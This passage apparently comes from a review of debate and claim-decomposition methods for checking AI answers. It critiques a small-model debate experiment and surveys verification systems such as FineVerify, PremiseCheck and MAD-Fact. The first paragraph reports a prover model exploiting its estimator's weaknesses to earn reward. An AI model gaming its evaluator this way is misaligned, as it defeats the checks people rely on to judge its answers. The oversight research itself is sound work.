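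In the main experiment, the prover and the estimator were both copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and they debated QuALITY questions. In up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned from the checkers' verdicts on subclaims, and every fifth round the prover learned to earn more reward. The result was negative, as either the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses or both players settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou concluded that incentives that are good in theory need not produce strategies that models can learn, and argued that the models' small size was not the only cause of the failure.

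Their evidence is too narrow to establish that. The theorem needs an estimator good enough to match the prover, but before training this one sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so it was unlikely to become that good. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, since the estimator was trained to be accurate on each subclaim instead of to win a zero-sum game. The checkers were far stronger than the players, whereas debate is meant for checkers weaker than the players. The failure suggests that the debaters were weak and their training was inadequate. It is not evidence that the answers lack explanations, because people can answer QuALITY questions by reading the text.

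Programs that check AI answers claim by claim provide more direct evidence about decomposition, though usually without an opponent. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a search question into the requirements an answer must meet. Human reviewers checked 30 splits from each of two models and judged all 30 from GPT-5-mini and 29 from Gemini 3 Flash faithful to the original question. But a compound question already lists its requirements, so splitting it is a different task from finding the lemma that makes a theorem easy.

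Other systems separate facts from inferences much as Harth did. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that finds which earlier steps each step of a solution depends on, then checks the step against those alone. It can then identify a step that follows correctly from a false premise. *PremiseCheck* (2026) divides peer review comments in a similar way and requires every premise to be a sentence that a checker can understand without reading the comment. Harth's reader had trouble with "y = a·b" because it couldn't be understood on its own.

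Splitting can also leave out the hard part. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), one model extracts single factual claims from a long answer, and several others debate each claim. The first model discards suggestions and subjective statements, so a good result covers only the part of the answer that was split into checkable facts.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats lost context as a main source of error in fact-checking. Evidence may support each part of a claim even though the parts come from different events, or a quote may seem to support a claim until one reads the surrounding text. Ought's example of the high-school activists shows the second problem. Both quotes were genuine, but only the rest of the review revealed that one of the "kids" had graduated from college.
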